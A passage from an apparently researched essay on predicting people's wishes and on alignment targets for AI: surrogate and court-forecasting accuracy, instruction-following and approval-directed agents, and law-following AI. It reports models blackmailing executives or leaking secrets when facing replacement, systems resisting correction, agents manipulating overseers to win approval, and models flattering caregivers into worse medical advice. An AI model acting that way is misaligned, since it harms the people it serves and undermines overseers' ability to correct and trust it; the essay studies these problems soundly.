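GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule. It seems to have applied the law of the couple's home state whatever the governing law required, which made it consistent but wrong in every Wyoming case. When two human judges disagree about the same rule, a higher court can see that at least one of them has made a mistake. If every court in Wyoming relied on GPT-4.1, they would all make the same mistake, and no disagreement would reveal it.

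## The medical and legal results on a common scale

Surrogates correctly predict a patient's answer about 68% of the time, and the best FantasySCOTUS crowd model got 80.8% of Supreme Court cases right. These figures are weak evidence that courts applying written law are easier to predict than a close relative, because 80.8% was the best score among 277,201 models and neither figure means much without a base-rate predictor's score on the same questions.

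The table converts the main results to skill scores, where 0 means no gain over the base rate.

| Predictor | Task | Accuracy | Base rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | All scenarios in the 2006 review | 68% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Surrogates | Scenarios in the 2007 comparison | 78.4% | 78.5% | −0.005 |
| Legal experts | Supreme Court, 2002 term | 59.1% | About 63% | −0.11 |
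| Six-fact model | Supreme Court, 2002 term | 75.0% | About 63% | 0.32 |
| Majority of all FantasySCOTUS participants | Supreme Court, 2011–2016 terms | 66.4% | 64.6% | 0.05 |
| Average FantasySCOTUS crowd model | Supreme Court, 2011–2016 terms | About 74% | 64.6% | 0.27 |
| Best FantasySCOTUS crowd model | Supreme Court, 2011–2016 terms | 80.8% | 64.6% | 0.46 |
| Stiglitz's model | Supreme Court, 2024 term | 82% | 73% | 0.33 |

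The pooled 68% has no skill score because it comes without a base rate. Surrogates' skill would be 0.20 if the most common answer to each question was right 60% of the time, and −0.07 if it was right 70% of the time.

For the legal results, the base rate is the accuracy of always guessing "reverse". The 63% used for 2002 is an average over 35 recent terms, so it is only a rough estimate of that year's rate. Feldman puts petitioners' historical success rate at 66% or more, and a 66% baseline would lower the experts' score to −0.20 and the model's to 0.26.

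Forecasts of the same court range from less accurate than the base rate to much more accurate. The forecasting method therefore matters at least as much to accuracy as the fact that the subject is law.

### Baselines that adapt

The medical baseline is harder to beat than the legal one. The rule Shalowitz and colleagues tested predicts treatment in some scenarios and refusal in others, while "always guess reverse" gives the same answer in every case.

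Suppose 80% of patients would want antibiotics if they were otherwise healthy, and 80% would refuse them if they were in a permanent coma. A rule that predicts "treat" in the first scenario and "refuse" in the second is right 80% of the time, while a rule that always predicts "treat" is right 50% of the time. A surrogate with 78% accuracy has a skill score of −0.10 against the first rule and 0.56 against the second. The table therefore makes the court forecasters look better than they should.

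The statistical model in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* shows how much the baseline can matter. It got 70.2% of outcomes right over two centuries, during which the Court reversed in only about 40% of cases. The same 70.2% gives three very different skill scores:

| Baseline | Baseline's accuracy | Model's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "reverse" | 40% | 0.50 |
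| Always guess "affirm" | 60% | 0.26 |
| Guess the most common outcome of the previous ten terms | 67.5% | 0.08 |

The ten-term baseline had a small unfair advantage, because the researchers chose that window knowing it would do nearly as well as any other.

The six-fact model is a closer legal equivalent of the medical rule, because it varies its guess with the type of case without using statutes or precedents. Measured against it, the 2002 experts have a skill score of −0.64, while surrogates roughly tied with the medical rule. The test is harsh for the experts, because the model was trained on 628 rulings by the same nine justices, whereas the medical rule came from a few opinion surveys. But a baseline that adapts is not always harder to beat, because the refitted six-fact model did slightly worse than "always reverse" in the 2024 term.

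The medical comparisons may favour the baseline in another way. Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, built the majority-based predictor that outperformed surrogates. Only 27 of the 36 combinations of four treatments and nine scenarios met its threshold for inclusion. Patients presumably disagreed most about the other nine, where a surrogate's personal knowledge would have been most useful.

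### Why easy disputes seldom reach a court

Most legal questions never become lawsuits, because the answer is obvious or the parties settle. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that the disputes left for courts are not a random sample.

Suppose an injured woman sues a careless driver for $100,000, and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 more in total than settling. In Priest and Klein's model, the case goes to trial only if she puts her chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than he does. Otherwise there is some payment that both would prefer to a trial.

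*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) shows why such large gaps mostly arise in close cases. If the woman thinks the driver's conduct falls exactly on the line between careful and careless, she gives herself a 50% chance of winning. If his view of the facts is one standard deviation more favourable to him, he gives her a 16% chance, and they go to trial because of the 34-point gap. But if she thinks her case falls two standard deviations short of the line, she gives herself a 2.2% chance and, with the same disagreement about the facts, he gives her 0.1%. They then have little reason to pay for a trial.

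Supreme Court cases go through more filters. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990) notes that the cases parties choose to appeal are also an unrepresentative sample. The justices then choose their cases from thousands of petitions. A lawyer who predicts only 60% of those cases correctly might still get nearly all of her clients' everyday questions right. Surrogate studies have no comparable filter, and many include questions that most patients answer the same way.

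Selection doesn't always leave the hardest cases, however. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Only 10% of the claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Doctors won most of the trials, so predicting a win for the doctor would have been fairly reliable. Klerman and Lee conclude that research has largely confirmed that tried cases are unrepresentative, but has given only modest support to Priest and Klein's prediction that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of them.

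### Routine decisions

Routine decisions should better show how predictable rules are in ordinary use, but there are fewer good figures on them. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024), in *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, asked two doctoral students in employment law to predict 1,371 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. The students read short summaries of the facts and claims and chose among four outcomes: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or something else. They predicted about 69% of the outcomes correctly. We cannot convert this figure to a skill score without the base rate, though 69% is harder to reach with four possible answers than with two.

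Even this sample leaves out much of the tribunal's routine work. Xie and colleagues started with 52,339 cases and kept the 19,090 whose decisions ran to more than a page. Many of the others were simple procedural matters, such as a claimant withdrawing or an employer never responding. Anyone who knew the employer had not responded could probably have guessed the result. If a forecaster got 95% of the one-page decisions right and 69% of the longer ones, overall accuracy would be about 86%.

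Complaints about mis-sold insurance are also fairly routine. In a contest described by the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law (2017), lawyers and an AI system built by the start-up CaseCrunch predicted whether Britain's Financial Ombudsman would uphold such complaints. The lawyers were right 62.3% of the time and the AI system 86.6%. CaseCrunch organised the contest, although two outside judges checked that it was fair.

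The published results do not include a base rate. With only two possible answers, always giving the more common one would have been right at least half the time, so the lawyers' skill score was at most about 0.25. If the ombudsman decided 70% of the complaints the same way, the lawyers scored −0.26 and the AI system scored 0.55. According to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Beats Human Lawyers in CaseCrunch Prediction Showdown* (2017), the lawyers had links to the rules on which the ombudsman bases decisions. The organisers thought their system won mainly because it better accounted for the importance of "non-legal factors".

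Benefits offices apply detailed rules on a much larger scale. USDA (2026), the US agriculture department, reported a payment error rate of 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year for SNAP, the federal food assistance programme. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of the money paid, not the share of decisions that officials got wrong. It measures whether officials followed the rules, not whether anyone could predict their decisions. Still, a family who worked out their entitlement correctly would probably receive roughly that amount in most cases.

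Error rates differ between states, even though the programme is federal. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* gives the state's rate as 5.9% and reports that only ten states were below 6%. Some of the variation may come from who applies, since a household with irregular earnings is harder to assess than one with a fixed pension.

Written criteria can also have little influence on decisions. *Street-Level AI* (2025) examined how well the scores that caseworkers are supposed to use predicted which homeless households received intensive housing services. It measured how often a household that received services ranked above one that did not, where 50% is chance. One widely used score achieved 69% for single adults but only 53% for families, so it was almost no help in predicting caseworkers' decisions about families. Rankings by language models predicted decisions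 no better overall.

### One relative and many forecasters

The best crowd model combines 22 people's forecasts, while a surrogate usually answers alone. Combining forecasts helps when people make different mistakes. If 11 people are each right 68% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time.

Relatives make correlated errors because they have heard the same stories about the patient and often share a tendency to predict too much treatment. In the Swiss family study, a random relative was right 67% of the time, and each family had about three people making predictions. If their errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right about 75% of the time, but family discussion reached only 71%. Legal experts can share mistakes too, which may be why Martin and colleagues gained little by pooling the experts' forecasts.

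Choosing good forecasters seems to have improved FantasySCOTUS predictions more than having many forecasters did. In Katz and colleagues' results, following the single most accurate participant with at least five past cases gives a skill score of 0.23, compared with 0.05 for following the majority of all participants.

A hospital cannot choose surrogates this way, because it has no record of how well each relative predicts the patient's wishes. A man could create one while he is well by answering a questionnaire and asking each of his children to predict his answers. But if his children are all about equally accurate, as the Swiss results suggest, he would gain little by choosing the best predictor.

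### Rulings and hypothetical answers

Court forecasters also have the advantage of learning whether they were right. A FantasySCOTUS participant can see dozens of rulings in a term and adjust, whereas a daughter may make one decision about life support and never find out whether her father would have agreed. Forecasters can also learn from the justices' questions at oral argument, while an unconscious patient can't give the family any similar clues.

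Hypothetical answers are also less stable than rulings, and the ordinary skill score doesn't adjust for that. In the study of couples' tastes, for example, participants repeated 53% of their ratings. If the achievable maximum is set at 53% instead of 100%, the younger couples' skill score rises from 0.03 to about 0.13.

This correction would not show a gain for the surrogates in the 2007 comparison, because they were 0.1 points below the baseline and lowering the maximum cannot make that difference positive. It would help only on questions where they had beaten the base rate.

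Court forecasters' accuracy presumably has a limit below 100% too, since a nearly undecided justice might have voted the other way a week later.

### Knowing the judge

The legal forecasts also depend heavily on knowledge of particular people. FantasySCOTUS participants predict the votes of named justices. The statistical model that covers two centuries uses each justice's past record of reversing lower courts, casting liberal or conservative votes, and dissenting. In the 2002 contest, most experts said the justices' ideologies and policy preferences were important to their predictions, although they also gave great weight to the Court's earlier opinions.

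Some justices are easier to predict than others. Average accuracy across all the crowd models was 73.0% for Justice Clarence Thomas and 72.2% for Justice Anthony Kennedy. Always guessing "reverse" would have been right 57.5% of the time for Thomas and 63.7% for Kennedy, so the skill scores are 0.36 and 0.23. The 2002 experts also predicted the most ideologically extreme justices best and those near the centre worst. Similarly, couples predicted each other's strong likes and dislikes better than their mild ones.

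Surrogates get many answers right by knowing what most people want. Both surrogates and court forecasters combine information about individuals with general patterns, so comparing their accuracy does not isolate the value of personal knowledge or of written rules.

The more useful difference may be how many similar decisions a forecaster has seen the person make. In 2002, a forecaster who had never met Justice O'Connor could look up her votes in hundreds of earlier cases, whereas a daughter may have known her father for forty years without seeing him make a decision about a ventilator. Ahn and colleagues' survey results are consistent with this, since a person's earlier answer was a better guide than a language model working from a long description.

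## AI that aims at what a particular person would want

Like the daughter at the bedside, an AI system that works for one person has to act on wishes that person has not fully stated. Researchers who favour this alignment target disagree about which wishes the system should follow. Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, and that flight has two changes and lands at 3 a.m. An assistant that does what she says will book it. One that does what she means will probably ask whether she would pay £30 more to arrive at noon. One that does what she would want on reflection might decide that she is exhausted and would rather stay at home.

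### Saying, meaning and wanting on reflection

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), the alignment researcher Seth Herd argues for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that follows instructions as the person intended them. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that pursues goals, reflects on itself and directs its own learning. He calls his preferred target "do what I mean and check" and compares such an AI to a good employee. If her boss asks her to increase sales of one product, she won't do it by taking customers from another. Even if she is certain he badly wants a holiday, she won't arrange cover for his job without asking him.

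Herd's system would learn what people usually mean by their words, not what they want from life. He thinks this makes the problem much easier because developers would not have to work out what is good for people before launching it. He estimates that language models already correctly interpreted what people meant more than 90% of the time in 2024, but he cites no study.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, proposed a more reflective target in 2014, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). In *Approval directed agents*, he imagines an AI agent that works for a man called Hugh. For each available action, the agent estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely rates anything himself, so he can oversee many agents and still have time to relax.

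The agent's choices depend on how Hugh would assign the ratings. Suppose it is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it assumes Hugh would know whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh would give the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If he would give −200 to a crossing that ends in collapse and 0.9 to an unnecessary detour, crossing has an expected rating of −1.01 and the detour about 0.90, so the agent takes the detour. An agent can therefore predict Hugh's preferred route correctly 99% of the time and still be dangerous. Plain accuracy scores for surrogates have the same problem, because they don't measure how harmful the errors are.

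In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them is aligned, even if he prefers oranges. By this definition, a devoted daughter who gets a third of her father's wishes wrong is still aligned with him. The surrogate studies therefore provide little evidence about whether developers can build a system that tries to serve someone, but a lot about how often such a system might misjudge what that person wants.

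### Unforeseen cases and second chances

The main attraction of a personal target is that nobody has to foresee every situation. The woman going to Lisbon, for example, doesn't have to write a rule about flights with two changes. Living wills depend on such foresight, and most of those in the American Medical News figures did not cover what happened to the patient. An approval-directed agent can wait until a case arises and then estimate what Hugh would approve of.

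She is also awake, unlike the father in hospital, so she can explain what she meant, cancel the booking and tell the assistant not to do it again. Herd relies heavily on this kind of correction. He expects the people in charge to question a system about how it interprets commands, and to shut it down and rebuild it if they dislike the answers. That requires AI to improve slowly enough for them to notice mistakes in time. Joe Carlsmith makes the related argument in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that safe instruction-following can tolerate more error than giving AI long-term goals that it pursues as hard as it can.

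Building an AI that accepts correction may be harder than it sounds. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd points out that a system trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist a new one. If its goal is to fetch coffee, changing that goal would stop it from fetching coffee. He suggests ranked standing orders, with shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and pursuing the current task last. He admits that this feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack".

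### The common answer in one person's name

AI agents that represent individuals already show a weakness also found in the surrogate studies. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where people's AI agents debate issues on their behalf. An agent can write its user's opinion from a stored profile without involving her, or interview her about the topic first.

When agents wrote opinions from stored profiles, the average similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.745, where 1 means practically identical. When they wrote after topic interviews, the average was 0.649. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider mix of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747) as those written from stored profiles.

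The similarity isn't necessarily an error, since the users may really have agreed, and only 33 opinions came from interviews. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) compared agents with the people they represented. Twelve UK residents completed a survey about their values and homes, then spent about an hour correcting and testing a description that GPT-5 would use to answer for them. Later, each person and their agent separately answered questions about new household energy scenarios.

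The agents did well when most participants agreed with each other and worse when they were divided, the same pattern as in the Swiss family study. People sometimes chose a neutral answer, but the agents never did. People's numerical answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. In one scenario, a company wanted to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Every time a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the slowdown. The interviews had not covered electric cars, so the agents relied on general values, while people thought about needing the car in a hurry.

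Sim and colleagues' resuscitation agent matched 56 of the 75 choices, or 75%, that participants recorded before seeing the agent's. In nine of the other 19 cases, the participant decided afterwards that the agent's opposite choice was right for them, which raised the total to 65, or 86.7%. Always predicting the majority's choice in each scenario would have matched 53 of the original answers, so the agent's skill score is about 0.14. This baseline has a small advantage because it uses the same 15 people's answers, but it still accounts for most of the agent's success.

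### Agents that do not know when to ask

Ten of Fell's 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. They had watched it answer three interview questions but had not seen how it did on the later ones. If the agent got an interview question badly wrong, Fell could revise its description. Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine", because helping to build an agent gives people reasons to trust it that have little to do with how it will answer new questions. Like the Swiss couples, the participants felt more certain than their results justified.

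An agent can also act as if it knows more than it does. Suppose the woman going to Lisbon says she prefers direct flights and morning flights, but the only direct flight leaves in the evening, so her preferences don't settle the choice. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models systematically fail to tell such cases apart from ones where the user's preferences do determine an answer. An agent built on one of these models might book the evening flight and tell her it had followed her wishes.

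This affects the agent's ability to ask the person what they want, which was supposed to be the great advantage of a personal target. *iPrefBench* (2026) gave seven leading agents 130 phone tasks with incomplete instructions. Some missing details were in the user's activity history, and others were available only from the user. The agents had most trouble recognising which information they could get only by asking. Christiano anticipated something like this. He suggested that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make the agent consult him even when it correctly knows what he wants, so that it also asks when it wrongly thinks it knows.

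Asking people what they want won't help much if they don't know yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested how well five language models helped simulated shoppers find products. All five did well when they received the shopper's full preferences at the start. They did worse when shoppers formed their preferences during the conversation, and no model made up the difference by talking to them. People who fill in living wills often haven't formed their preferences yet either.

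### More data, more questions and no wishes of its own

The comparison with relatives is unfair to AI in some ways. A system could read every message a person has sent, whereas a daughter remembers only a few conversations about hospitals. But more data has so far helped less than one might expect. On Habermolt, opinions from longer profiles were slightly more like other people's (a correlation of 0.15), though people with long profiles may just resemble each other. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tested 54 language models on records of real users' daily lives and found that they still struggled to understand those users. In the survey experiments, a person's earlier answer to the same question was a better guide than the model.

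That favours frequent, specific questions, which an AI system can easily ask. The topic interviews on Habermolt seem to have made opinions more distinctive, though users who completed an interview may have had stronger views to begin with. Relying on users to correct their agents afterwards is less promising. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the site, only eight had revised an opinion, even though the site sent weekly emails asking them to review their agents' work. When a user corrected her profile, the change affected future opinions but not those the agent had already submitted in other debates.

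An AI system also doesn't have to project its own wishes onto the user, because it has no treatment or holiday that it wants for itself. But it has a default answer learned from its training, which can replace the user's view much as projection does. In *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023), Kaj Sotala suggests that people care for others partly by simulating what those others would want and enjoying the thought of their getting it. He concedes that people probably do this well because other people's minds resemble their own, and a language model has less of that resemblance to rely on.

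When agents act for many people, a default answer could do more damage than projection, because agents running on the same model may all lean the same way, as Fell's did on electric cars. Daughters who project will make different mistakes, and some of these will cancel out in a vote.

### Flattery

A system can also fail someone by agreeing with her too readily. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 cases based on clinical guidelines and other professional sources, divided equally between elderly parents, children and animals. A language model played the caregiver, and the model under test played the doctor or vet. In some conversations the caregiver asked neutral questions, and in others the caregiver kept asking for a worse treatment for up to five turns. The researchers counted how often the tested model's advice became inappropriate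 in cases where it had answered a neutral first question appropriately.

| Model | Neutral questions | Caregiver wanted worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most models resisted the first request. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of first replies, but the total rose to 42.0% after one more message. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-reducing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while listing the medical objections. A parent who asks for that medicine presumably wants a healthy baby, and giving in to her request works against that goal.

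The true effect may be smaller than the table shows, because another language model judged the advice. On a sample of conversations, that model and two medical trainees all found that requests for worse care raised the failure rate, but the model put the increase at 46.7 percentage points and the trainees put it at 20.0 and 16.7. Real caregivers may also give up sooner than simulated ones.

In 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers also compared a patient asking for herself with an adult child asking on her behalf. Requests for worse care raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when the patient asked and 33.4 points when the child asked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A patient has some claim to choose worse treatment for herself, but under substituted judgment a child asking on her behalf has much less. Yet when the models first gave in to a caregiver's request, they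 asked about the patient's preferences or recommended checking them only 12.6% of the time.

The researchers scored advice against medical guidance rather than patients' wishes, so some of these sons may have been right about what their mothers wanted. But a model can't tell whether they were unless it asks. Telling the models to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the children's cases, it cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% when the caregiver combined a request for worse care with another kind of pressure, such as distress.

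### Whose wishes, and at whose expense

The son and his mother illustrate the general objection that personal targets require somebody to decide whose wishes count. Herd points out that a system's boss may die, an impostor may imitate her, or the members of a committee may give conflicting orders. He has no good solutions but doubts that these difficulties will stop developers from trying.

One reply is to give everybody an agent and combine the results. On Habermolt, agents propose joint statements and rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Low and colleagues found that these winning statements represented users' views well but were vague. When they instead asked a single language model to write a specific statement, the result was more useful to policymakers but less representative. How much less depends on the judge. One AI judge thought the specific statement represented users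 better than a plain summary 26% of the time, compared with 62% for the winning statement. A second judge found little difference between the two, with figures of 87% and 93%.

An AI agent can harm people who have no agent of their own. A reader who replied to Herd's 2025 essay argued that training models to refuse harmful requests will not be enough, because capable systems will have too many ways to hurt third parties for developers to list. The reader concluded that a system would have to weigh the consequences for others itself, applying human values as well as following orders. Herd partly agreed. He had assumed that developers would rank instructions above a system's moral judgment, because a system that puts its own values first might refuse correction, but he accepted that they might mix the two. Law is an obvious source of limits on agents, since it already restricts what employees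 may do for a boss.

This objection is more serious because an obedient system gives the person it obeys the power to do whatever the system can do. Herd notes that vicious people seem over-represented among leaders. Sotala thinks it may be fairly easy to make an AI system care about only one person or a small group. If so, who builds such a system would matter a great deal.

Herd would let only a few people control very powerful AI, probably with government involvement, and hopes that good advice from the AI will make them wiser. Restricting control reduces the chance that someone reckless gets hold of such a system, but it makes it even more important who those few people are. The advice also helps only if they ask for it and listen. A holiday-booking assistant raises few of these worries, so the objection applies mainly to extremely capable systems that aim at what a particular person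 would want.

### Changed minds

A system that aims to satisfy someone can succeed by changing what that person wants. Steven Byrnes discusses a possible defence in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). (IDA is Christiano's plan for building approval-directed agents, which Byrnes doubts would work.) An agent that tries to maximise the rating a person called Hugh eventually gives could do very well by brainwashing him, but brainwashing scores terribly if the agent instead rates each plan by how Hugh would judge it today. Byrnes compares this to a man who admires Hugh for his honesty and would love his approval, but does not want to win it with a trick because the Hugh he imagines would be appalled.

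*MONA* (2025) describes a training method with a similar aim. In one version, an overseer rewards each action according to how useful she expects it to be, without seeing what the agent does next. The agent therefore gains little from a scheme whose purpose she can't see. According to the paper, this protection weakens if the agent can nudge her into completing the scheme herself.

Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. Hugh cannot judge plans that he doesn't understand, and a system that considers billions of plans cannot show him each one. The system therefore needs a learned stand-in for Hugh, which may differ from the real man. This stand-in acts as a surrogate, so it could make the same mistakes as the relatives and language models in earlier studies. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* proposes questioning the agent at random and very thoroughly about why it acted as it did, and severely penalizing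 suspicious answers. These checks could catch a deliberate scheme, but they would be less likely to catch an honest error about Hugh.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone has changed her mind for good reasons. One of Fell's participants supported making a discounted energy tariff depend on the time of day, partly so that people would not just sit and watch television. In its answer, the agent stressed how hard it would be for some households to change their routines. The participant then said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent may have found the participant's considered view, or it may have offered a kinder self-image that was pleasant to accept. The nine reversals in the resuscitation study are equally ambiguous.

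Low and colleagues suggest that when users edit an opinion, the site should ask whether the agent got it wrong or they have changed their minds. The answers would separate simple errors from new views, but they would not reveal manipulation, because a user whose agent had talked her into something would honestly say she had changed her mind.

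## AI that aims at law or written principles

One argument for law-abiding AI compares humans, in a future where machines are vastly more capable than people, to retirees who have to move abroad. Such retirees would look for low prices and for people who respected their savings, and they would care much less whether those people shared their values. Humans would likewise have property but few skills to sell, and they could live comfortably among machines with strange goals if the machines respected property rights. They would be safest if the machines used the same law to keep the peace with each other, because the machines would then have their own reason to preserve it.

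One reply is that a machine that shared someone's values would do more for her than one that only traded with her. But she would struggle to check that it did, because she could not follow the reasoning of something much smarter than herself. Companies already pose this problem, since an inspector can find out whether a factory gave its workers their breaks, but nobody can work out whether its break policy is the best one by everybody's values. Rules therefore matter most to people who did not build the machine and have no reason to trust whoever did. However, if one system took control of everything almost at once, only its builder would have had a say, and the system's values would matter more than its respect for law.

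The retiree is also safe only if the locals keep respecting the law after he has nothing left to offer them. An AI system would need some reason to obey the law when it would gain by breaking it.

### Henchmen and law-followers

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to a boss and obey the law only when breaking it would do the boss more harm than good. A henchman may still break few laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so the police won't stop him.

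The henchman, like Holmes's bad man, cares about law only because of the penalties for breaking it. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to act more like people who accept the law in Hart's sense, treating a legal duty as binding even when nobody would catch them. They worry that a henchman in a government job would lack an official's fear of punishment. Suppose a prison warden secretly stops a prisoner's medicine because the prisoner was rude to a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Under US law, the prisoner could sue a human warden but not an AI one, because the relevant statute covers only a "person". The state itself may be immune from suit.

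O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, points out that some countries already do something similar. Spain, for example, can fine an investment fund in the fund's own name, although the fund is not a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues would also make agents pass a test of law-following before taking sensitive government jobs, but they are less sure what to require of private companies.

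The proposal does not require an agent to obey every law. It puts far more weight on the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law than on the rule against jaywalking. Within those legal limits, the agent would still do what its user wants, so developers would still have to solve most of the problems of working out what a person wants.

### Law as a coach

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) thinks that earlier writers treated law too much as an umpire and too little as a coach. He imagines asking an AI assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500. The only good room there costs $1,000, while an equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis charges far less.

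Courts have spent centuries working out how people who act for others should handle problems like this. Under the duty of loyalty, the assistant may not pick a hotel because its developer earns a higher commission there. It should interpret the request in light of the user's past bookings and ordinary commercial practice. When it should realise that the instructions have two possible meanings, it normally has to ask before acting. That last duty is sensible, but writing it down will not help an agent that fails to notice the ambiguity, as leading agents often did in the tests with incomplete phone tasks.

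Boeglin also argues that AI can learn law more easily than ethics, because courts have published a huge number of worked examples and lawyers agree about what is legal more often than people agree about what is right. As evidence of this agreement, he says that appeal courts affirm over 90% of federal trial court decisions. That figure probably overstates how much lawyers agree, because appeal courts defer to trial judges on many questions and so affirm some decisions they would not have made.

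He adds that AI may already predict case outcomes better than people can. In the forecasting study he cites, the statistical model of two centuries of Supreme Court decisions only narrowly beat its toughest baseline. Newer forecasters have done better, but mostly on Supreme Court cases, which have little in common with tasks like booking a hotel.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and combines these ideas. Boeglin and O'Keefe are among its 17 authors, so the three papers do not independently support each other. The survey describes three ways AI systems could use law. They could obey its content, borrow judges' methods for interpreting unclear instructions, or copy legal structures such as the duty of loyalty. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound". An AI system that keeps the law may still flatter users or give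 them terrible advice, so developers need other methods too.

The papers differ mainly in emphasis. O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent crimes and abuses of power, while Boeglin wants to teach AI systems how to serve people well. Kolt and colleagues include both aims but treat obedience to law as the minimum.

Developers would also have to decide whose law applies. Suppose an agent running on a server in Virginia buys something from a seller in Brazil for a user in Berlin. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the user, the developer, the servers and the people affected as possible answers but don't choose among them. Many of the federal judges who had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law got it wrong, even though their question was much simpler.

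### The letter and the spirit

Hernandez Delgado argues that O'Keefe and colleagues don't say enough about whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. She thinks both choices cause trouble.

Under the rule that allows no more than four hens per lot, an agent that wants more eggs and follows only the wording might split the garden into two lots or buy ducks. To follow the spirit of the rule, it has to work out why the town limited hens, perhaps because of noise or smell, and how much of either the neighbours should have to tolerate. She argues that an agent that can do this is already making the moral and social judgments that a legal target was meant to avoid. Aiming at the spirit of the law therefore "collapses back into value alignment", or building AI that acts on moral values.

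Kolt and colleagues would train AI systems in accepted methods of legal reasoning. Courts consider a law's purpose and earlier rulings, and they reject absurd readings. Professional rules also forbid lawyers from making frivolous claims. These methods still involve value judgments, but the agent can often rely on someone else's. An agent that wonders why the town limited hens can read the council's minutes and predict what the council wanted, much as a surrogate predicts what a patient wanted. It doesn't need to share the council's values to do this. Hernandez Delgado's objection is much stronger when the minutes give no reason, or when half the council cared about noise and the other half wanted to protect a local egg farm, because the agent would then have to choose, as a judge does.

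O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss an agent that follows its best prediction of what a court would decide. In making that prediction, the agent could not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. They compare it to a federal judge who must predict how a state's highest court would rule, and who may not base the prediction on one of its justices being easy to bribe.

Hart objected that a judge has no use for a prediction of her own ruling. This is less of a problem for an AI agent, which can defer to a real court. The practical problems are more serious. Some legal limits on government almost never come before a court, so the agent would have no ruling to predict. The agent would also often be wrong about contested questions that do reach a court, since even Stiglitz's fine-tuned model wrongly predicted 10 of 56 Supreme Court cases.

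A decision procedure that O'Keefe published in 2022, which Boeglin quotes, shows how hard it is to design an agent that doesn't reason like the bad man. The agent refuses to do anything clearly illegal. But if an action is only possibly illegal, the agent reasons just as a henchman would, asking a human or AI adviser about the likely legal consequences and weighing them against the benefit to its user.

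Loopholes remain a problem even with an agent that has good legal judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following agents to have strong incentives to find legal ways around obstacles, including ways that lawmakers would have blocked had they foreseen them. Kolt and colleagues reply that lawyers already exploit loopholes for their clients, and that AI systems could help lawmakers find and close them. But agents might still find loopholes much faster than legislatures can close them.

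Hernandez Delgado also doubts that developers can make AI systems follow the law any more reliably than they can give them good values. She cites 2025 experiments in which Lynch and others placed 16 models in simulated companies. Some models blackmailed executives or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's, although recognizing that blackmail is wrong does not require a subtler understanding of law. Explicit instructions against such behavior only partly reduced it.

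More encouragingly, she describes a test by Mavi and others, who gave eight models 322 requests for help breaking the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90% of the time. But the requests were blatant, and refusing one is easier than obeying the law throughout a long task when breaking it would help.

### Unjust laws, gaps and conflicts

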